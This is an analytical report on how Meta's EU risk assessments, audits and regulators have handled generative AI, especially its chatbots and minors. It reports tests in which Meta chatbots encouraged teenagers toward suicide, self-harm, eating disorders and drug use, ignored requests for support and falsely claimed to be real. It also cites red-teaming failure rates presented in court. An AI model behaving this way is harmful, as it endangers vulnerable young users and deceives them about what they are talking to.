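*Does Meta Care About User Safety?*, from the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US research and advocacy group, criticises Meta for handing more of its internal risk reviews to AI. EPIC argues that a good assessment has to go beyond the technology and consider who will use a product, in what social setting, and in what unexpected ways. The Billie case supports this view, because the character might have passed a test of whether it stayed playful and friendly, yet the danger came from who was talking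 to it.

US senators responded quickly to the reports. In a letter to Meta dated 19 August, the Office of Senator Schatz (2025) cited both Reuters stories and warned that children probably do not understand the implications of what they share with a chatbot. In *Letter to Meta on AI Chatbots*, Markey (2025) asked Meta for a copy of the standards and called on it to stop giving minors access to the chatbots until it could show they were safe for minors.

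### Tests of the chatbots

Common Sense Media (2025), a US non-profit that reviews technology for families, tested Meta AI using accounts registered to teenagers. It found that the chatbots readily promoted suicide, self-harm, eating disorders and drug use, ignored requests for support, and regularly misled teenagers by claiming to be real. It recommended that nobody under 18 use Meta AI, which was open to users aged 13 and over. Meta replied that it does not permit content encouraging suicide or eating disorders and that it was working on the problems.

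Independent testers ran these tests on a product that teenagers were using. But testers who look for failures will find some in any chatbot, and Common Sense Media's announcement gives no failure rate.

In February 2026, at the trial of a lawsuit accusing Meta of failing to protect children, New Mexico presented June 2025 results from Meta's own "red-teaming", in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. Axios reported from the court that a Meta chatbot had failed 66.8 percent of the tests on child sexual exploitation and 54.8 percent of those on suicide and self-harm. Meta responded that the chatbot was unreleased and that it had decided not to launch it because of the test results.

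If so, the testing served its purpose, and the 66.8 percent is not an estimate for the assistant that Europeans were using. It also isn't an estimate for ordinary conversations, because red-teamers choose prompts that are likely to cause trouble. The results do show that by June 2025 Meta could measure how often a chatbot failed for each kind of harm. Virkkunen was still expecting the assessment of Meta AI that month, and Meta completed its yearly reports two months later. Equivalent figures for the released assistant would have been far more informative than a list of policies, and Meta could very likely have produced them.

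### Changes for teenagers, and how far the evidence applies in Europe

Meta tightened its rules for teenagers in stages. At the end of August 2025, it said it was training its chatbots not to talk with teenagers about self-harm, suicide or eating disorders, and to avoid romantic conversations with them. It also limited which AI characters they could use. In October it announced controls that would let parents switch off chats with AI characters, and in January 2026 it said it would suspend teenagers' access to all AI characters until a new version was ready. Teenagers could still use the main assistant.

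The suspension is a much stronger measure than the parental controls because it does not depend on anyone changing a setting. Internal TikTok figures that Chapman and Steinberg collected from US litigation show how much defaults can matter. Between 77 and 91 percent of users had daily screen-time reminders, which TikTok had switched on by default, while only about 1.5 percent used screen-time breaks, which they had to turn on themselves.

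Nearly all the evidence about how Meta's chatbots behave comes from American journalists, testers and courts. The EU assistant launched without image generation, so some of the dangers found elsewhere did not apply to it at first. It is also unclear when and in what form European teenagers could use AI characters, so the findings on romantic conversations and on chatbots that claim to be real may not apply to them. The findings on self-harm and eating disorders are more likely to apply, because those conversations need only text.

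## How auditors, regulators and civil society have judged the reports

Most published judgements are about Meta's reports as a whole, or about the reports of all the large platforms together. The Commission has made the clearest judgement on generative AI, but it covers only scam advertisements.

### The audits

When Meta released its first published audit in November 2024, it announced that over 90 percent of the auditor's conclusions showed full compliance. The auditor, Ernst & Young (EY), had checked Meta's compliance with the DSA paragraph by paragraph. According to Meta, EY reached a conclusion on 54 of these "sub-articles". It found five shortfalls, which it marked "except for", and none serious enough to be marked "adverse". It gave no conclusion on another 14 sub-articles because the Commission was investigating Meta on them.

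The percentage is accurate for the 54 sub-articles it covers. If the five shortfalls fell under five different sub-articles, 49 of the 54 passed in full, or 91 percent. Adding the other 14 to the total means EY confirmed full compliance for 49 of 68, or 72 percent. That isn't Meta's true compliance rate either, because the 14 are not failures, but it better reflects how much EY left open.

Holznagel's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* lists the sub-articles that EY left out for Facebook. They include Article 34(1), the duty to assess systemic risks, Article 34(2), on influencing factors, and Article 35(1), the duty to reduce the risks. The only other paragraph of Article 34 is 34(3), which requires a platform to keep its supporting documents for at least three years. The "over 90 percent" figure therefore does not measure whether Meta identified the right risks, from generative AI or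 anything else.

EY's reason was that the investigations might produce significant evidence against Meta, so it could not be sure it knew enough. Holznagel considers the gaps illegitimate. Article 37 does not expressly let an auditor skip a duty because a regulator is investigating it, and EY itself wrote that Meta had cooperated fully. Article 37(5) does allow an auditor to give no opinion if it cannot form one, but the auditor must explain why. An open investigation evidently doesn't make an opinion impossible, though. FTI Consulting audited X's risk assessments while the Commission was investigating X, and reported that it had not seen evidence that X conducted them "in a robust and effective way".

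A complete audit by EY might still have contributed little on generative AI. Its contract with Meta ruled out "opinions of legal interpretation", which left Meta to define the law's ambiguous terms. EY did audit YouTube's risk assessment, but Holznagel reads that audit as mostly a check of procedure. For instance, EY inspected the criteria YouTube used to score probability and severity, but there is no sign that it considered whether the criteria were good. EY also declined to give any assurance on the "design, operation, and monitoring" of YouTube's algorithmic systems, and its other audits contain similar statements. This matters for generative AI because chatbots and the classifiers that look for AI-made abuse are algorithmic systems.

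The 2025 audits left the same gap. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares 23 of them. Facebook and Instagram were the only services that received no overall opinion, because of the number of open Commission investigations. X faced the same obstacle but received a negative overall opinion.

Across all the audited platforms, KPMG found few negative opinions on assessing and reducing risks, but fewer than half were fully positive:

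| Duty | Fully positive | Positive with comments | Negative | No conclusion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Assess systemic risks, Article 34(1) | 32% | 45% | 5% | 18% |
| Consider influencing factors, Article 34(2) | 41% | 36% | 5% | 18% |
| Keep supporting documents, Article 34(3) | 87% | 9% | 4% | 0% |
| Reduce the risks, Article 35(1) | 30% | 43% | 9% | 17% |

Across all duties, 79 percent of audit opinions were fully positive. Auditors particularly wanted platforms to better document how they assess new products and functions. That would be a fair criticism of how Meta handled its assistant, but KPMG did not direct it at Meta. KPMG named AI and minors as the two focus areas in 2025 but gave no audit result for AI. KPMG has a stake in how people see these audits because it audits TikTok.

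Meta answers each audit in an "audit implementation report". The five findings it had to answer in 2024 were minor. Its Ad Library didn't explain why some ads had been taken down, and users of Facebook Dating could not turn off recommendations based on their activity. Meta had already fixed both problems. The other three findings concerned missing detail in its transparency reports, such as a breakdown of moderation measures by type of violation. None concerned AI or risk assessment, because EY had not judged that work. As long as auditors keep to this practice, audits won't cover the duties on which the Commission has the most doubts about Meta.

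A clean audit conclusion is not strong evidence of compliance. Campaigners had complained that Facebook and Instagram did not remember a user's choice of a feed without profiling, and Holznagel notes that EY did not raise the point. In May 2026 the Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, opened two investigations into whether manipulative design keeps people from choosing such a feed (*Two investigations commenced into Meta, in respect of Facebook & Instagram*, 2026).

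### The Commission's cases against Meta

In April 2024, the Commission opened proceedings against Meta under the DSA over matters including deceptive advertising and disinformation. It opened a second set, concerning minors, on 16 May. Meta said that year that it had "solutions in place that comply with the requirements". The Commission has since issued four sets of preliminary findings, and Meta can reply to them before the Commission takes any decision.

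In its first set of findings, in October 2025, the Commission found that Meta gave researchers too little access to data and had not set up adequate ways to report illegal content, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission accuses Meta and TikTok*. These findings did not concern the risk assessments, but the one on data access still matters here. If outsiders cannot measure how much AI-made content people see on Facebook, they have to rely largely on Meta's own account of the risk.

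In April 2026, the Commission found that Meta's risk assessment had not adequately identified the risks to children under 13 on Facebook and Instagram, and that Meta appeared to have disregarded scientific evidence that younger children are more vulnerable. The Paypers' *EU finds Meta in breach of DSA over minor access failures* reports that roughly 10 to 12 percent of children under 13 in the EU use one or both services.

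The same mistake would carry over to assessments of generative AI, though that finding was not about it. Meta's minimum age is 13, so an 11-year-old on Instagram is using a false age. If Meta assesses its assistant, or the effect of AI-made images, only for users it believes are at least 13, it leaves out the youngest users. Safeguards that depend on age would also treat the 11-year-old as a teenager or even an adult.

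In July 2026 the Commission objected to addictive design. It wants Meta to disable autoplay and infinite scroll, and Meta could face a fine of up to $12 billion (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU: Meta's autoplay and infinite scroll breach the DSA*). Infinite scroll can do harm without any user breaking a rule, so the Commission is treating Meta's own product as a source of systemic risk, as it would also have to treat Meta AI.

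The Commission criticised Meta's handling of a generative AI risk only in its December 2026 findings on scam advertisements. The criticism concerned fake endorsements by public figures and did not extend to election deepfakes or the assistant.

These cases move slowly. KPMG counted 58 requests for information to all platforms under the DSA by January 2026. These had led to 15 investigations, of which only three had concluded, two with binding commitments and one with a fine. In Meta's case on minors, the April findings came almost two years after proceedings opened. In that time Meta launched its assistant in the EU and changed its chatbot rules for teenagers more than once.

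The Commission has gone further against two online marketplaces, Temu and AliExpress, which it fined in 2026 for poor risk assessment. The Temu case best illustrates the standard it applies. In its preliminary findings of July 2025, the Commission objected that Temu had relied on general industry information instead of specific details about its own marketplace. By that standard, Meta would need evidence about fakes on Facebook and Instagram, not just a general statement that AI makes fakes cheaper to produce.

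### What the European Board for Digital Services wrote about generative AI

The European Board for Digital Services brings together the national regulators that enforce the DSA. Each year it must work with the Commission to publish a report on the most prominent and recurrent systemic risks and on best practices for reducing them.

The first DSA report on systemic risks came out on 18 November 2025, with generative AI among its main themes. Creatives Unite's *First DSA Report Points to Key Systemic Risks on Large Online Platforms* (2025) summarised it as describing growing risks to minors and to democratic processes, "often worsened by generative AI".

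The second report of the European Board for Digital Services (2026), dated 1 July 2026, covers February 2025 to February 2026, a period that includes Meta's August 2025 assessments. It lists risk factors for 15 areas and names AI in 12 of them, including counterfeit goods and public health. The exceptions are terrorist content, discrimination, and physical and mental well-being.

Commentators had left open whether Meta discussed nudifiers, but the Board's quotations from Meta's reports show that it did in its 2025 report on Instagram. Meta listed "AI kissing apps, nudification tools, and breastfeeding content" among the new trends that might affect adult sexual exploitation. It also wrote in that report that "GenAI advancements" could affect risks to public security.

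Both passages fit the pattern described earlier, in which Meta mentions AI as a trend within an existing category of harm. As the Board quotes them, neither contains an estimate of how common the problem is on Instagram or how much Meta's measures reduce it. The second is the kind of general observation that did not satisfy the Commission in Temu's case.

The Board also quoted Facebook's 2025 report on the sexual exploitation of children. In that passage, Meta described offenders who use coded keywords, move conversations to other services and return with new accounts after a ban, but didn't mention AI. Google's passage on the same subject mentions generative AI giving offenders instructions or helping them groom minors. These are short quotations, so Meta may have covered AI elsewhere.

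The Board's discussion of AI assistants went further than anything analysts have found in Meta's reports. It wrote that generative AI features built into platforms may harm minors and mentioned concerns about chatbots' effects on their mental well-being. It also published evidence from civil society. Democracy Reporting International found that several chatbots made up information about candidates and voting rules when asked ordinary questions, and that none consistently sent people to official sources. Save the Children Denmark warned that children now come across AI tools by default, without looking for them.

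Oddly, the Board does not include AI among its own risk factors for mental well-being, where a chatbot that deepens a user's crisis would seem to belong. The Board covers AI most fully when discussing fake images, and less fully when discussing conversations.

The Board also reads Article 42 as requiring platforms to publish their ad hoc assessments as well as the yearly ones. Under that reading, if Meta sent the Commission an assessment of its Meta AI assistant, the public should be able to read it.

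For mitigation, the Board listed labels and watermarks on AI-made content, a shared technical standard for recording a file's origin, blocks on certain chatbot prompts, red-teaming, and protection for celebrities who opt in. Meta uses at least some of these. The DSA asks the Board to identify best practices, but it refused to call any of these measures a "best" or even a "good" practice. It explained that a measure may be common because it is cheap or easy to introduce rather than because it works.

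It also wrote that nothing in its report assesses any platform's compliance with Articles 34 and 35. The mention of AI labels and the quotations from Meta's reports therefore can't be cited as an endorsement of Meta or as findings against it.

*Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (2026), a paper published by the Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society in Berlin, calls the Board's first report largely "a descriptive compilation of outputs" and objects that readers cannot match its claims to its sources. The second report is slightly better because it gives page numbers for quotations from platforms. But it still attributes most risks and nearly all mitigations to "some providers", so readers cannot tell from it whether Meta reported red-teaming its assistant.

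### Civil society and academic reviews

The organisations that have studied Meta's reports most closely have mostly not focused on generative AI. Liberties and EPD examined how platforms assess risks to civic discourse and elections, using four benchmarks:

- whether a platform looks for risks in its own structure or only in misuse by others
- how broadly it understands civic discourse
- whether outsiders can assess and measure how well its mitigations work
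- how open it is about its governance and about the influence of the people it consults

Meta received three "weak" scores and one "very weak" score. How a platform handles deepfakes could affect several of these scores, but none is specifically for generative AI. ECNL's five lessons also concern method, including the unexplained benchmarks mentioned earlier.

Chapman and Steinberg compared Meta's reports with internal company documents that came out in US lawsuits. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's summary, *Measuring Risk I*, describes "significant gaps" between what the companies claim publicly about mitigation and the evidence of how they handle the risks. This is stronger evidence than a reading of the reports alone, because it draws on what the companies knew. However, lawyers suing Meta and TikTok uncovered much of it, and they had an incentive to look for damaging documents. The comparison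 focuses on minors and recommender systems, not on AI.

The fact-checking organisation Maldita.es centred its submission to the Board on AI-made content, and the Board quoted its view that the risk from AI-generated disinformation "has increased exponentially". But fact-checkers such as Maldita.es and EFCSN mainly document what circulates on the platforms, not how well Meta assessed it. Among the commentators, Bernard comes closest to judging what the reports say about generative AI, remarking that the 2025 round contained surprisingly little that was new.

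### Is the main objection fair?

Reviewers repeatedly criticize Meta for describing systemic risk as something other people cause on its platforms, and for offering no measure of whether its mitigations work.

The first claim is partly wrong, because Meta can treat its own systems as a cause of harm. In its 2025 report on Facebook, Meta listed several of its own failings as risks to free expression, including moderation that removes too much and classifiers that work poorly in some languages and dialects. Bernard notes that Meta also described a period of over-enforcement in late 2024, which it said it had recognised and reversed. Meta has also admitted that its account recommendations can connect minors with dangerous adults.

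Meta admits its failings selectively. It was willing to publicise over-enforcement in 2025, when it was loosening its content rules anyway. Meta would be more persuasive if it were equally frank about features that earn it money or that it wants to promote, such as its AI assistant.

"Misuse" is also a reasonable description of much of the AI content on the platforms. Scammers make fake endorsements, and people use nudifiers on photographs of classmates. The platform's design affects how far the results spread, but the harm starts with someone's decision to deceive or humiliate. The objection to that description is much stronger for Meta AI, which is Meta's own product.

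There is also a good argument against defining systemic risk too broadly. The Board warned that the category for civic discourse and elections is not a "catch-all" for speech that makes debate unpleasant, and that mitigations must respect lawful political speech. If Meta had to treat every obviously satirical AI video of a minister as a threat to elections, for example, it would probably remove a lot of legitimate satire.

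The complaint about effectiveness is harder to answer. When Meta published the 2024 audit, it cited a team of over 1,000 people working on DSA compliance and more than 20,000 hours spent supporting the auditor, but those figures measure effort. Meta's risk ratings and counts of removed ads also do not show how much harm its controls prevent.

Measuring the effect of a mitigation is difficult, but Meta is unusually well placed to do it. The Board relayed a proposal from civil society groups that platforms publish the results of A/B tests, in which a company shows two versions of a feature to different groups of users and compares their behavior. Meta could show one group an AI info label on realistic videos, leave the label in the menu for another group, and publish how often each group shared the videos. For the assistant, it could publish failure rates like those made public at the New Mexico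 trial.
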